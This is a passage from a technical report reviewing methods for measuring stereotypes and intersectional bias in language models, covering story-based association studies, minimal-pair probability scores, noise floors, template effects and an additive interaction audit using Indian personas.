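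A pairing can also appear in both columns without being two-way in any single model. The appendix, which names the models behind many of the results, lists five models in which farming led to illiteracy and three others in which illiteracy led to farming. Only five models linked Jewish people with business, finance or law in both directions: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and two versions of Qwen 3.5. Another 11 did so in one direction.

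### How raters judged harm

Le Jeune and colleagues recruited 247 people in the UK to judge which associations were harmful, because they did not want to decide this themselves. The raters read a sentence describing each association, without seeing the stories. For example, one sentence said that low-income characters had a basic education more often than other characters did. Raters marked on a five-point scale whether the association reinforced a harmful stereotype. About eight people rated each association, and it counted as harmful if the median rating was 4 or more, which requires at least half of them to agree.

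The raters also judged whether each pattern was common in real life. Most thought so for non-binary people in creative jobs, but not for Jewish people in finance. The researchers did not compare the stories with population statistics, so the study cannot show which real differences the models exaggerate.

Le Jeune and colleagues call their threshold conservative, but with only eight raters it can be erratic. The link from "rural" to "retired" counts as harmful even though its average rating was 2.9, just below the middle of the scale. The link from "urban" to "childless" averaged 4.3, well above the 3.6 for high income and "Jewish". The instructions may also have influenced one result. They gave the link from basic education to conservative views as an example of what people could see as a harmful stereotype, and the raters then judged that link harmful.

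About 90% of the raters were white. Only 7% were Black or Asian, an average of fewer than one such rater per association. British raters may also miss stereotypes that readers in Cairo or Delhi would recognise. The researchers chose raters from a single country because raters with opposing cultural assumptions would disagree more, and they treat the counts for other languages as minimum figures. A more varied panel would solve only part of the problem, because the list of attributes omits some important distinctions, such as caste.

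The 23 models also rated the associations, and their average ratings agreed moderately with the human ones, with a rank correlation of 0.62. The models tended to rate associations involving religion, immigration or income as less harmful than people did, and those involving gender as slightly more harmful. These differences were at most about 0.3 points on the five-point scale.

### Different pairings in ten languages

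When a model produced a harmful association, it did so in only one or two languages about half the time. English stories linked Latin American immigrants with low education, for example, while the link from "rural" to "illiterate" appeared mostly in languages whose stories were set in developing countries. Other associations, such as administrative work with women, appeared in all ten languages.

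Some associations that seem specific to certain languages may be more widespread, because each model wrote only 36 stories per imposed value in each language. If an association were real in all ten languages but a test this small detected it a fifth of the time, it would show up in two languages on average. But chance cannot easily explain the whole pattern. French, Italian and Dutch shared many harmful associations, and they still formed a group in 81% of random resamples. Spanish and Portuguese formed a weaker group, perhaps because most of the characters in both came from Latin America.

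Before running a further set of tests, the researchers predicted that stories in each language would contain fewer harmful associations about the majority groups among its speakers, and more about minorities, than stories in other languages. They report that the significant results supported this prediction with two exceptions, but the full results support it less.

| Prediction | Tests with enough data | As predicted | Opposite | No significant difference |
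|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer harmful associations about majorities | 14 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| More harmful associations about minorities | 26 | 7 | 4 | 15 |

Muslims were a minority in eight of these tests. None showed a significant increase, and the one in Spanish showed a decrease. The researchers attribute that decrease to the comparison languages, which were only Portuguese and Arabic.

How often a group appears could explain some of the successes. In the Hindi stories, 84% of characters with a known origin were South Asian, so no imposed attribute could make that origin much more likely. This alone would reduce the number of associations leading to "South Asian". Six of the seven increases for minorities involve regional groups that were unusually common in stories in the language where the increase appeared. For instance, people from sub-Saharan Africa made up 10% of characters in French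 and 1% to 4% in the other languages. With more such characters, a test can detect weaker associations. If benign associations about the same groups rose just as much, the increase would be weak evidence of prejudice.

### Pairings that run through a third attribute

All seven results that contradicted the prediction about majorities concern Christians. Models produced more harmful associations about them in the seven languages whose speakers the researchers classed as mainly Christian than in Arabic, Chinese and Hindi. Le Jeune and colleagues think the word "Christian" evokes a different kind of person in each language. In English, they argue, it evokes a poor Latin American immigrant, whose low level of education is linked to class and origin and has little to do with religion.

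The invented numbers below show how this could work. They give the number of characters with a basic education.

| | Latin American | Other origin | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | 30 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 35 of 100 |
| Other religion | 6 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 15 of 100 |

Christians have a basic education more than twice as often as the others. But the share is 60% among Latin Americans of any religion and 10% among everyone else. Religion is linked to education only because Christians are more often Latin American.

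In this experiment the prompt fixes the character's religion, so nothing in the story can have caused it, whereas in a survey of real people, origin might affect both religion and education. Unless the result is a chance finding or an extraction error, the word "Christian" makes a poorly educated character more likely. How it does so remains uncertain, which matters for the remedy because training a model to portray Christians differently may achieve little if the problem is its portrayal of Latin American immigrants.

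The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. In the 26,712 English stories with a Christian main character, 78% of those characters had a low income, 48% were immigrants and 46% were Latin American. But Latin Americans made up 37% of all characters with a known origin in the English stories, so the Christians' origins were not very different from everyone else's. Low incomes may also be common across all the stories, since some are about applying for food stamps or struggling to make ends meet.

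Only 828 of the English stories came from prompts that imposed Christianity (36 situations for each of 23 models). So in nearly all of the 26,712 stories, the prompt imposed something else and the model added the religion. A better test would compare the 828 with stories whose prompts imposed another religion, and then compare Christians with non-Christians of the same origin.

The data needed for this already exist, since the extractors recorded 19 attributes for every story. Le Jeune and colleagues left such analyses to future work because the analyses require assumptions about which attributes influence which, so they report all their associations without claiming to know the cause. Several other associations could also arise through a third attribute. For example, "conservative" may lead to "retired" only because it leads to "aged 65 or over".

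A new experiment could impose two attributes at once, for example by asking for a story about a Christian from North America. If the link with low education disappeared, that would support the explanation. Such prompts would also allow a test of intersectional bias in the strict sense, which is whether a combination of identities has associations that differ from what adding the effects of each identity would predict. StereoTales does not show this in its published results because it imposes only one attribute and counts pairs.

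### Errors in reading the stories

The researchers compared the extractors' answers with their own reading of 30 stories in English and French. On average, 86.5% of the answers matched, 8.7% were "unknown" where the researchers saw a value, and 4.8% gave a different value. Different values were most common for immigration status and professional field, at 4 of the 30 stories each. With so few stories, the true rate for each could be anywhere from about 4% to 31%. The published check omits the other eight languages and region of origin, which is central to the findings on language and on Christians.

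Random extraction errors usually make associations look weaker, but consistent errors can create associations that the stories don't contain. For example, an extractor that treated a Spanish surname as proof that someone was an immigrant would find a false link between Latin Americans and immigration. The extractors' instructions forbade inferring one attribute from another, and the majority vote removes errors that only one extractor makes. But two of the three extractors were versions of Google's Gemini, and they could outvote the third if they made the same error.

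Missing values can also distort the results. The largest lift among the harmful associations, 116.7, is between "child" and "asexual" in one model's stories. That model wrote 2,160 stories with an imposed age, 360 of them about children. A lift this high is possible only if the extractors recorded a sexual orientation for 18 or fewer of those children. The extractors may have labelled a few as asexual because the stories mentioned no attraction.

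### Stories that impose two identities, or none

An earlier study, *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023), did specify race and gender together, using prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." The researchers collected 2,700 descriptions from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, covering 15 combinations of race and gender. Even after they removed explicit references to race and gender, a simple classifier could identify which group a GPT-4 description portrayed with about 96% accuracy.

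The models used more words from a list of racial stereotypes than people did when they answered the same kind of prompt, but only words that were not negative, such as "tall" and "athletic". A test for hostile language would have missed this. These results concern how models describe an identity, not which other identities they add to it.

Cheng and colleagues counted a word as distinctive of Asian women if it was significantly more common in their descriptions than in both those of white people and those of men. This rule can pick out words with no special connection to the combination of race and gender. Suppose "graceful" is equally common for women of every race and rare for everyone else. It will be more common for Asian women than for men, and also more common than for white people as a group, because that group includes men and non-binary people. "Graceful" would then count as distinctive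 of Asian women, although its use depends only on gender.

In *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*, Pan, Raj and Zhu (2026) had three small open models write stories set in 87 places about characters of different genders, races or religions, alone or in pairs. Another model then listed each character's main traits. In the smallest model's stories, the number of traits associated with Asian characters rose from 335 when they appeared alone to 684 when they appeared with a character of another race. When the researchers asked for stories about conflict and disappointment, "struggles to communicate" became a much more frequent trait of Asian characters. These results also link an identity to a trait, and the study tested gender, race and religion separately.

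The study measures how distinctive a trait is for a group by comparing that group only with the group that has the trait least often. Three of the four races could therefore share a "distinctive" trait. For example, "nostalgic" was among the top results for both white and Asian characters.

All these designs guarantee that every chosen group appears, so they cannot show which groups a model would leave out. Shieh and Monroe-White, in *language models generate widespread intersectional biases*, avoided this by naming no identity in their prompts, an approach they call laissez-faire, and examined 500,000 outputs from five models. Which characters appear then depends on the model, but researchers have to infer their identities from cues in the text.

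Even models from one developer can differ greatly in the gender of their main characters. In the StereoTales data, Le Jeune and colleagues found that about 60% of GPT-5.4's main characters were women, while about 60% of GPT-5 Mini's were men. Lift does not show this difference, because it divides by each model's own base rate.

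## When a probability gap is not a bias: testing stereotypes against their opposites

Collecting stories takes thousands of outputs and a second model to analyze them. Comparing the log-probabilities of two sentences that differ only in an identity label takes less work. If a model assigns a higher probability to "Boys are good at math" than to "Girls are good at math", researchers usually conclude that it has learned the stereotype. Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Minimal Pair*, showed that such a comparison can indicate a bias in the wrong direction.

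### Girls who are both good and bad at math

Their example uses the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B model. They gave it the word "Boys" or "Girls" and measured the average per-token log-probability of the rest of the sentence.

| Ending | After "Boys" | After "Girls" | Boys minus girls |
|---|---|---|---|
| are good at math | −3.15 | −2.82 | −0.33 |
| are bad at math | −3.26 | −2.78 | −0.48 |

The last column is the single-pair score:

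single-pair score = log P(attribute given group) − log P(attribute given comparison group)

A positive score should mean that Llama associates the attribute with the group, here boys. The −0.33 in the first row therefore suggests that it associates girls with being better at math, and the −0.48 in the second that it associates them with being worse. Both scores are negative because both endings are more likely after "Girls", possibly because people write more often about whether girls are good at math than about whether boys are. That would be another case of reporting bias.

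Stepanova and colleagues therefore subtract the second score from the first:

difference of differences = −0.33 − (−0.48) = 0.15

Anything that makes both endings more likely after "Girls" by the same amount cancels out. This leaves a small link between boys and being good at math, the opposite of what the first row suggested.

This calculation has the same form as a log-scale interaction between two identities, but with an attribute in place of the second identity. Embedding association tests already compare two groups on two opposite lists of words, and Bao and Gries compared masculine phrases with feminine ones. Many later tests based on sentence probabilities dropped the second comparison. The matched contexts in Hafner and colleagues' gender audit have the same weakness when used with one label at a time, because one context might make every gender label more likely.

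### Measuring the link in bits

The difference of differences keeps its sign, so positive and negative results cancel when researchers average over many stereotypes. For averages, Stepanova and colleagues prefer a score based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing the group reveals about the attribute. They start by treating the attribute and its opposite as the only possible endings. If x is the average log-probability of the attribute after a group's name and y is that of its opposite, the attribute's share is

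q = eˣ / (eˣ + eʸ)

In the example, the share for "good at math" is 0.527 after "Boys" and 0.490 after "Girls". With p as the average of these shares, the score is

mutual information = average over groups of [q × log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) × log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

The score is 0 when the groups have equal shares and cannot exceed 1 bit. For boys, girls and math, it is about 0.001 bits. Realistic values are small, and even shares of 45% and 55% give 0.007 bits. For small differences, the score grows roughly with the square of the difference of differences.

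Mutual information is never negative, so random errors add up instead of cancelling, and noisy measurements can look like bias. The shares also come from per-token averages, so they are not real probabilities. If each ending had four tokens, the full log-probabilities would give shares of 61% for boys and 46% for girls.

### How often the two scores conflict

To find out how common the problem is, Stepanova and colleagues took 158 to 194 stereotypes in each of four languages (English, Spanish, Russian and Chinese) from an existing collection. They had two language models write up to 20 paraphrases of each stereotype and an opposite for each paraphrase, such as "are quiet and reserved" for "chatter constantly". They told the models not to create opposites by adding "not", because language models handle negation badly. A classifier then removed any opposite that did not clearly contradict the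 original.

Across nine models and model versions, they report contradictory preferences for 17% to 30% of stereotypes, but they describe this figure in two ways. In the text, they say that the model preferred both an attribute and its opposite for the same group. This would happen half the time if the two gaps were unrelated, so 17% to 30% would mean that single-pair scores usually carry information about the attribute. In the caption to their chart, they instead say that the direction of the bias changed once they included the opposite. That also requires the second gap to be the larger one, which would happen a quarter of the time if the gaps were unrelated. On this reading, the models did about as badly as if the gaps were unrelated.

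The method depends on good opposites. Native speakers accepted more than 90% of a sample of the opposites that the classifier had kept, but they also accepted at least 80% of those it had rejected. The classifier may have been too strict, as the researchers think, or the speakers may have been too lenient.

### Testing the scores on ovens and paraphrases

Nobody knows how strongly a model "should" associate boys with math, so Stepanova and colleagues checked their approach on facts about objects. They used a well-known collection of norms from 2005, in which about 30 people listed the features of each everyday object. They chose 12 pairs of opposite features, such as cold and hot, and compared sentences such as "The oven is cold" and "The oven is hot". The models' shares separated cold objects from hot ones well. They did worse on "warm" and "cool", where the objects were mostly clothes and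 bedding.

This shows that the shares reflect ordinary associations between words. It provides less evidence about stereotypes, which are usually weaker and more disputed than the association between ovens and heat. The researchers also did not report how the single-pair score did on the same test, so it is unclear how much the opposites helped.

In a harder test, the researchers split each stereotype's paraphrases into two random halves, ranked the stereotypes by strength in each half, and compared the rankings. Across 200 splits, the average rank correlation was 0.62 for mutual information and between 0.63 and 0.68 for two versions of the absolute difference of differences. Correlations were highest in English and lowest in Chinese.

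Those correlations compare averages over about five paraphrases. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how a test's reliability changes with its length. For a correlation of 0.62, it gives a reliability of roughly 0.25 for a single paraphrase and 0.77 for a full set of ten. A score from one wording is therefore weak evidence about a stereotype, even when compared with a score for the opposite stereotype.

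Stepanova and colleagues also found that a paraphrase's similarity to the original hardly predicted how much the score changed. This shows only that close paraphrases change the score about as much as distant ones. The changes could still be large, so the finding does not establish the robustness they inferred from it.

### Identity labels without an opposite

"Young" has an opposite, "old", but "Muslim", "Asian" and "non-binary" do not, so researchers would need a substitute to test identity pairings this way. The obvious substitute is another label of the same kind, such as a different religion. The result then depends on which label they choose, as these invented log-probabilities show.

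| Ending | After "The non-binary person is" | After "The woman is" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| young | −4.0 | −4.2 | 0.2 |
| old | −5.5 | −4.9 | −0.6 |
| middle-aged | −7.0 | −7.5 | 0.5 |

The model associates "young" with the non-binary person when the comparison is "old" (0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8), but with the woman when the comparison is "middle-aged" (0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3). Both results are correct, but a headline that linked "young" to either person without naming the comparison word would be wrong.

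Mutual information adapts more easily because it can include a list of labels. Each label's share becomes its eˣ divided by the sum of eˣ over the list, and the score has one term for each label instead of only two terms in total. The researcher must still decide what belongs on the list, and adding a label changes all the shares.

The check for contradictions also works only for labels that exclude each other. If a model assigns a higher probability to both "young" and "old" after "non-binary", this shows no preference about age. Higher probabilities for both "Muslim" and "Asian" don't contradict each other, because many people are both. Some pairs need no test. Stepanova and colleagues dropped stereotypes such as "Working women can't be good mothers", in which the attribute's wording depends on the group. "The lesbian is a woman" has a similar problem, because "lesbian" already implies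 "woman".

Reversing the prediction, from "young" to "non-binary", requires four new sentences. Testing whether race changes the link between gender and math requires eight, because the researcher must calculate the difference of differences separately for Black and white children and then subtract one from the other. If every sentence has the same independent random error, the result has twice as much error with eight sentences as with two, so a false finding of interaction is more likely.

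### Rare labels, split words and long sentences

Subtracting an opposite does not remove every artefact, and the effect of word frequency can remain. When BERT fills the blank in "___ is a doctor", it gives "He" a probability of 0.615. Some of this may reflect a link between men and medicine, and some may only reflect that sentences begin with "He" more often than with "She". *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021) describes a correction, the log probability bias score, which divides the word's probability by its probability when the profession is also blank. The score is therefore a form of lift.

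This corrects for a word's base rate, but not for how poorly a model may have learned the word. Van der Wal (2026) points out in *Taking a Step Back* that words rare in the training text often get unreliable embeddings, which makes them unsuitable for measuring bias. A surprising result for "genderqueer" may therefore have little to do with genderqueer people. It helps to use several labels with similar meanings and to compare the result with those for equally rare words unrelated to identity.

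Tokenization causes errors that are easy to miss. Some programs score only the first or last piece of a split word instead of adding up the scores of all the pieces. Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tested ten open models on stereotypes in eight languages and found that a common method for locating the start of an ending was off by one token in nine of the models. In "He was exhausted" and "She was exhausted", it skipped the first word, which is the only one that differs. Printing the scored tokens exposes the mistake.

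Endings of different lengths are difficult to compare because both common scoring methods have a drawback. Adding up log-probabilities penalises longer endings, since almost every extra token lowers the total. Averaging them dilutes a difference that lies in one word. If that word raises the total log-probability of a stereotyped ending by 2, the average rises by 0.4 in an ending of 5 tokens but by only 0.1 in one of 20.

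Kumar's results in Hindi show this dilution. With averages, the models' preferences between two endings seemed weaker in Hindi than in English (typically 0.08 from neutral, compared with 0.12). With sums, they were slightly stronger in Hindi (0.39, compared with 0.35). Researchers can report both versions or use only pairs of endings with the same number of tokens.

### The noise floor

Even with these corrections, a procedure will usually find some difference when nothing relevant has changed. Kumar calls this difference the noise floor. A gap between two languages, models or groups is interesting only if it is clearly larger than the noise floor.

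The study used 362 English test items, most of them from two existing benchmarks. Each has a context, a stereotyped ending and a counter-stereotyped one. The score for an item is

score = e^(log-probability of stereotyped ending) / (e^(log-probability of stereotyped ending) + e^(log-probability of other ending))

with log-probabilities averaged per token. A score of 0.5 means no preference, and a higher one means that the model favours the stereotype. Kumar translated the items into seven languages. To measure the noise floor, he also translated the English items into German, Finnish or Japanese and back into English, which changed the wording but kept the language and, mostly, the meaning.

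Rewording typically changed a model's average score by about 0.008. The table compares this with the effect of translation. Its last column subtracts the average change from rewording, item by item.

| Language | Average score | Drop below English (0.536) | Drop beyond rewording, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.528 | 0.007 | 0.006 (−0.009 to 0.021) |
| French | 0.519 | 0.017 | 0.016 (0.000 to 0.032) |
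| Chinese | 0.517 | 0.019 | 0.018 (0.001 to 0.036) |
| Arabic | 0.516 | 0.020 | 0.018 (0.003 to 0.034) |
| Korean | 0.510 | 0.026 | 0.025 (0.008 to 0.041) |
| Swahili | 0.505 | 0.029 | 0.028 (0.010 to 0.046) |
| Hindi | 0.506 | 0.030 | 0.029 (0.015 to 0.043) |

All ten models scored lower in Spanish than in English, but the drop was no larger than rewording could produce. The drops in Hindi, Swahili and Korean were clearly larger.

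Most of the noise floor comes from the choice of test items. Rewording raises the scores of some items and lowers those of others. If these changes have a standard deviation of σ and average out to zero in the long run, the average over n items will still typically be off by

σ × √(2 / (πn))

With σ at 0.20 and 360 items, this is 0.008, about the size of the measured floor. With 36 items it would be 0.027, nearly as large as the drop in Hindi.

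Kumar also checked whether the test could detect a real effect. He took the reworded English items, made the stereotyped endings more likely by a known amount on the log scale, and reran the analysis. It detected a shift of 0.06 in 94% of runs, but a shift of 0.02 in only 19%. A study of this size that finds no difference therefore doesn't rule out a small one.

Simple mistakes can also hide a real effect. In one widely used copy of StereoSet, a benchmark of stereotyped sentences, label 0 marks the ending that contradicts the stereotype, but it is easy to assume the reverse. When Kumar reintroduced this error and a similar one in the other benchmark, none of the 70 combinations of model and language showed a reliable drop.

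Scores for single items were much less stable than the averages. After items were reworded by machine in English, their new scores correlated with the old ones at only 0.48. After translation, the correlation was 0.23. Kumar found that scores in the other languages were generally as far from neutral as in English, but the models favoured the stereotype on different items, so the scores partly cancelled out in the average. A lower average therefore doesn't show that a model is fairer in that language. The same caution applies to Stepanova and colleagues' finding that many models had weaker stereotypes about people from particular regions in Spanish, Russian and Chinese than in English.

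Researchers could measure a noise floor for identity labels too. For first names, they could split the names of white women into two random groups and see how large an apparent bias the test finds between them. For an identity pairing such as "non-binary" and "young", they could reword the sentence without changing either label and see how much the probability changes.

### Templates and the year 1990

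Researchers have often used bland templates, hoping the sentence itself would not affect the result. Delobelle and colleagues tested this with gender and professions in BERT by calculating bias scores for 20 random sets of professions with each of several templates. Neutral templates should produce similar rankings of the sets. But "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there", which contain the same words, produced almost unrelated rankings (a correlation of −0.07) when the test used the embedding of the whole sentence. With the embedding of the inserted word, the correlation was 0.47. The best protection is to use many templates, choose them before seeing the results, and report how much the results vary.

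Context can also change the question a model is asked. *Contextual StereoSet* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) added a place, a year, a style of speech and a type of listener to StereoSet items. A prompt might ask the model to imagine living in India in 1990 and gossiping with someone unlike itself. The model then chose which of three endings "most people would consider typical": a stereotyped one, its opposite or an unrelated one. The researchers shuffled the endings to guard against order effects.

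Basu and Chakraborty tested eight models on 4,229 items in 72 contexts. Setting the scene in 1990 instead of 2030 made every model choose the stereotype more often, by 1.5 to 8 percentage points. A model that has learned that attitudes have changed should give a different answer about what most people considered typical in 1990, so this shift need not be a fault. Basu and Chakraborty accept that their test may measure knowledge of stereotypes, and they argue only that a score from one context may not hold in another.

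Some of their other results did not hold in their larger test. On 50 sentence-completion items, Grok 4.1 chose the stereotype 11.7 points more often when the listener was unlike the speaker. On 1,847 items of the same type, with fewer contexts per item, the difference was −0.7 points. Gossip raised the figure in most of the models tested on the 50 items, but lowered it for the two Llama models and Mistral on sentence completion in the larger test.

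Adding any context could matter more than its content. For the smaller Llama model, on items where the options are whole follow-up sentences, specifying a place and a year lowered the share of stereotyped choices by 16.6 points on average. The difference between 1990 and 2030 was only 2.5 points. A study of one context therefore needs a neutral context for comparison, and ideally two, so that the difference between them can serve as a noise floor.

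Sampling adds variation when a model writes or chooses an answer instead of scoring text. Developers use a setting called temperature to control how random its choices are. In the test with 50 items, changing the temperature moved most models' results by less than one point but Grok's by 10.7 points. Repeating the test measures the variation from sampling, but it cannot reveal a problem with the wording, which stays the same in every run.

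### Measures that disagree

Van der Wal uses psychology's distinction between reliability, which is how little a result depends on chance, and validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to. A test can give the same answer every time and still measure the wrong thing. Repeated runs and paraphrases test reliability. One test of validity is whether different measures of the same bias agree.

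Early measures of bias often disagreed with each other. Delobelle and colleagues compared several of them on five masked models, including three versions of BERT. The log probability bias score had a correlation of 0.03 with CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark of stereotyped sentences, and −0.49 with Tan and Celis's embedding test. A model could look relatively biased on one measure and relatively fair on another. Some measures did agree, such as Tan and Celis's test and another embedding test, which had a correlation of 0.89.

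With only five models, a correlation has to be above about 0.88 or below −0.88 to be statistically significant, so even −0.49 could be due to chance. The measures also used different words and templates, and some covered more than gender, so they may disagree partly because they measured different things. Two embedding tests can also agree because they share the same flaw, so agreement doesn't prove that either is valid.

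### Comparing models with people

Another way to judge a measure is to compare its results with what people think. In *Theory-Grounded Measurement of U.S. Social Stereotypes in English Language Models*, Cao, Sotnikova and colleagues (2022) used 16 pairs of opposite traits from social psychology, such as powerless and powerful, or cold and warm. They asked Americans to rate how American society views 25 social groups, using a scale between each pair of traits. They asked about society's views because people may not admit to their own stereotypes. Of 247 participants, 133 passed the attention checks, and each group received 20 sets of ratings.

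The researchers then measured the same associations in BERT and RoBERTa. One of their measures corrects a trait's probability for its base rate, then subtracts the result for the opposite trait. This is the same calculation as the difference of differences, with a blank in place of the comparison group.

They also designed the sensitivity test, a new measure of how much the model's last layer would have to change to make a trait its top prediction for a group, compared with the change needed when the group is blank. A smaller change means a stronger association. They wanted to capture how resistant a model's predictions are to change. For example, a model may have been trained on so few sentences about blind people that a handful of new ones would change its predictions, while its predictions about men are based on far more text.

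The sensitivity test on RoBERTa matched people's responses most closely, with a Kendall correlation of 0.199. For two randomly chosen associations, the model's ranking by strength matched the participants' ranking about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A version of Guo and Caliskan's embedding test reached only 0.019 on RoBERTa and 0.111 on BERT.

Even modest agreement with people's ratings is useful, because random noise would not match them consistently. A measure that does must reflect something about how people see these groups. Researchers can also use the ratings to choose between measures that disagree.

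Cao and colleagues then applied the sensitivity test to pairs of identities, for which they had collected no ratings. They first checked whether word order mattered, for example by comparing "Asian teenager" with "teenage Asian person". The average correlation between the trait scores for the two orders was 0.69. The correlation between a pair and whichever of its two identities it resembled more was 0.56. Rewording a pair changed its scores substantially, so much of the apparent difference between a pair and its individual identities could come from the wording.

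They then looked for emergent traits, which scored higher or lower for the pair than for either identity alone. For combinations of race and gender, they compared the results with Ghavami and Peplau's survey of stereotypes. Of the traits the test identified, 83% were in the survey, and the test found 65% of the survey's traits. Random guessing scored 72% and 50%. The test also produced some odd results. For example, it identified mechanics of almost every nationality as especially trustworthy, because "mechanic" alone scored low for that trait and adding a nationality raised the score, though only to about average.

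Agreement with human ratings cannot show whether a measure is right, partly because the ratings have their own problems. A rater asked about "men" may picture white, straight men. An average rating of 50 can mean that everyone chose the middle of the scale or that half chose 0 and half chose 100. Cao and colleagues also picked the templates that agreed best with ratings of four of the groups, which makes agreement more likely.

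A model may have learned associations that people do not share or do not report, and an accurate measure of those associations would differ from human ratings. Making a measure more accurate can also lower its agreement with people. When Cao and colleagues corrected the older probability measure to count every piece of a split word, its correlation with the human ratings rose slightly for RoBERTa, from 0.169 to 0.175, but fell from 0.094 to 0.015 for BERT. The two versions used different templates, which may explain part of the change. A researcher who compared the versions only by their agreement with people would have chosen the uncorrected one for BERT.

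## Interaction or simple sum: an audit with 10,000 Indian personas

Many audits of language models report intersectional bias when a combination of identities fares worse than each of its parts. This rule is much like Cao and colleagues' test for emergent traits. Two biases that simply add up can satisfy it, as the invented counts of low-paid jobs showed. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul and colleagues measured how often the rule gives the wrong answer, replaced it with a comparison against the sum of the separate biases, and used the new test to audit 13 open models.

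### Five points away without an interaction

In their opening example, a model rates people for anxiety and depression. It gives a Hindu woman 3 more points for anxiety than a Hindu man, and a Muslim man 4 more points for depression than the Hindu man. If these effects add, a Muslim woman gets 3 more points for anxiety and 4 more for depression. On a graph with one axis for each rating, she is √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the Hindu man. That is farther than the Hindu woman (3) or the Muslim man (4), so under the rule it counts as intersectional bias, even though the Muslim woman's ratings are just the sum of the two separate effects.

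Published audits do reason this way. In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) had four models explain science and mathematics problems to students whose profiles gave their caste or race, income, disability and other attributes. The explanations for the most privileged and most marginalised profiles differed by up to 2.55 school grades in reading level. They concluded that the effects "compound non-additively" because this gap was larger than any single attribute predicts. But the Indian profiles had eight attributes, and eight separate effects of 0.32 grades each would also add up to about 2.55 grades.

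The rule's behaviour follows from simple geometry. Let u and v be arrows showing how far, and in which direction, each label moves the ratings from the average, with u the longer one. Without an interaction, the combination sits at u + v. The rule flags it if u + v is longer than u, which depends on the angle θ between the arrows:

|u + v|² − |u|² = |v|² + 2|u||v| cos θ

The right-hand side is positive whenever cos θ is greater than −|v| / (2|u|). For arrows of equal length, this holds at any angle below 120 degrees. For lengths of 4 and 3, the limit is about 112 degrees, and it approaches 90 degrees as the shorter arrow shrinks. Two labels with unrelated effects, whose arrows meet at a right angle, therefore always trigger the rule. Labels whose effects partly oppose each other can also trigger it.

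The rule can also miss a real interaction. Suppose that "woman" adds 3 points of anxiety and "Muslim" subtracts 4. The additive prediction for a Muslim woman is then 1 point below the Hindu man. If the model puts her 3 points below him, the interaction is −2. But the Muslim man is 4 points below him, further than she is, so the rule does not detect the interaction.

### The interaction contrast and the additive residual distance

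The standard measure of an interaction between labels a and b is the interaction contrast:

contrast = mean for a and b together − mean for a − mean for b + overall mean

In the invented table of low-paid jobs at the start of this report, the counts were 10 for white men, 16 for white women, 14 for Black men and 29 for Black women. The overall mean is 17.25, the mean for women is 22.5 and the mean for Black people is 21.5. The additive prediction for Black women is 22.5 + 21.5 − 17.25 = 26.75, so the contrast is 29 − 26.75 = 2.25. This is a quarter of the 9 calculated earlier, because the means for women and for Black people now include Black women.

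The same calculation gives 2.25 for white men and −2.25 for both white women and Black men, so an interaction in one group also shows up in the others. With only two labels per attribute, the contrast can show that race and gender interact, but not which group the model treats unusually.

Rahul and colleagues had many ratings per person and six attributes, so they extended the contrast in two steps. They first fitted a regression in which each label has its own effect and no two labels interact:

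predicted ratings = constant + gender + age + sexual orientation + class + religion + caste

They then subtracted each person's predicted ratings from the actual ones. For every pair of labels, they averaged these differences over everyone with both labels and calculated the length of the resulting arrow. This length, called the additive residual distance, is 0 in the example of the Muslim woman, apart from random noise. Interactions of the same size produce the same distance, whatever their direction.

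The regression includes all six attributes because a group may differ from others by chance. If the Muslim women in a sample happened to be poorer than average, the effect of poverty could appear as an interaction between gender and religion in a regression with only those two attributes.

### Strangers at a ferry landing

The audit used 10,000 personas, which are short descriptions of invented people. Each gives the person's gender identity, age, sexual orientation, social class, religion and caste, and places them in one of 50 scenes. For example, one persona is a woman waiting for a ferry who is a young adult, lesbian, lower middle class, Hindu and from the Kamma, a community in southern India. Gender always comes first, and the other attributes follow in random order.

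Rahul and colleagues assigned the attributes independently, except that religion had to fit the caste. This makes their effects easier to separate, but the personas do not resemble India's population, and some are contradictory, such as a man described as lesbian. They kept these personas because removing them would have left gaps in the comparisons. An interaction between contradictory attributes may just be a model's response to the contradiction.

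The models rated every persona on 82 statements, such as "This person is the life of the party", giving a single number for the strength of agreement. The statements came from questionnaires about personality, empathy, enjoyment of thinking, anxiety and depression. The 13 open models are all assistants with up to 24 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families. The researchers tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash separately.

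The six attributes give 971 pairs of labels. Rahul and colleagues excluded all 186 pairs of caste and religion because religion depended on caste. They also excluded 47 pairs of caste and class that had fewer than 50 personas each. That left 738 pairs to test.

### Keeping the single effects and removing the interaction

Even if no labels interact, a group's average leftover will rarely be exactly zero. To judge whether its distance from zero is larger than chance would produce, researchers need a null, which is simulated data without the effect they are looking for.

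Audits often build a null distribution by shuffling the identity labels among the people, which removes every effect of identity. Real data usually contain separate effects of gender or class, and these alone can make the result significant. A significant result therefore shows that identity matters, but not that two identities interact.

The Freedman–Lane null, named after two statisticians who proposed the method in 1983, removes only the interactions. It works as follows:

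1. Keep each persona's predicted ratings, which contain all the single effects.
2. Flip the signs of the persona's leftovers with a probability of one half.
3. Add the leftovers back to the prediction, fit the regression again and recalculate every distance.

Suppose 100 personas with the same two labels all score about 1 point above their predictions. After the random flips, about half score 1 point above and half 1 point below, so their average leftover is close to zero. The flips have removed the interaction but kept the effects of the separate labels, which are part of the predictions.

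Rahul and colleagues repeated this 2,000 times. They converted each distance to a standard score based on how much that pair's distance varied in the simulations, because small groups have noisier averages.

They also had to allow for the number of tests. If each of the 738 pairs had a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 37 would be flagged by luck. The researchers therefore recorded the largest score in each simulated dataset and flagged a real pair only if its score exceeded 95% of these maximums. This should limit the chance of even one false alarm in the whole audit to about 5%.

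### Tests on data with a known answer

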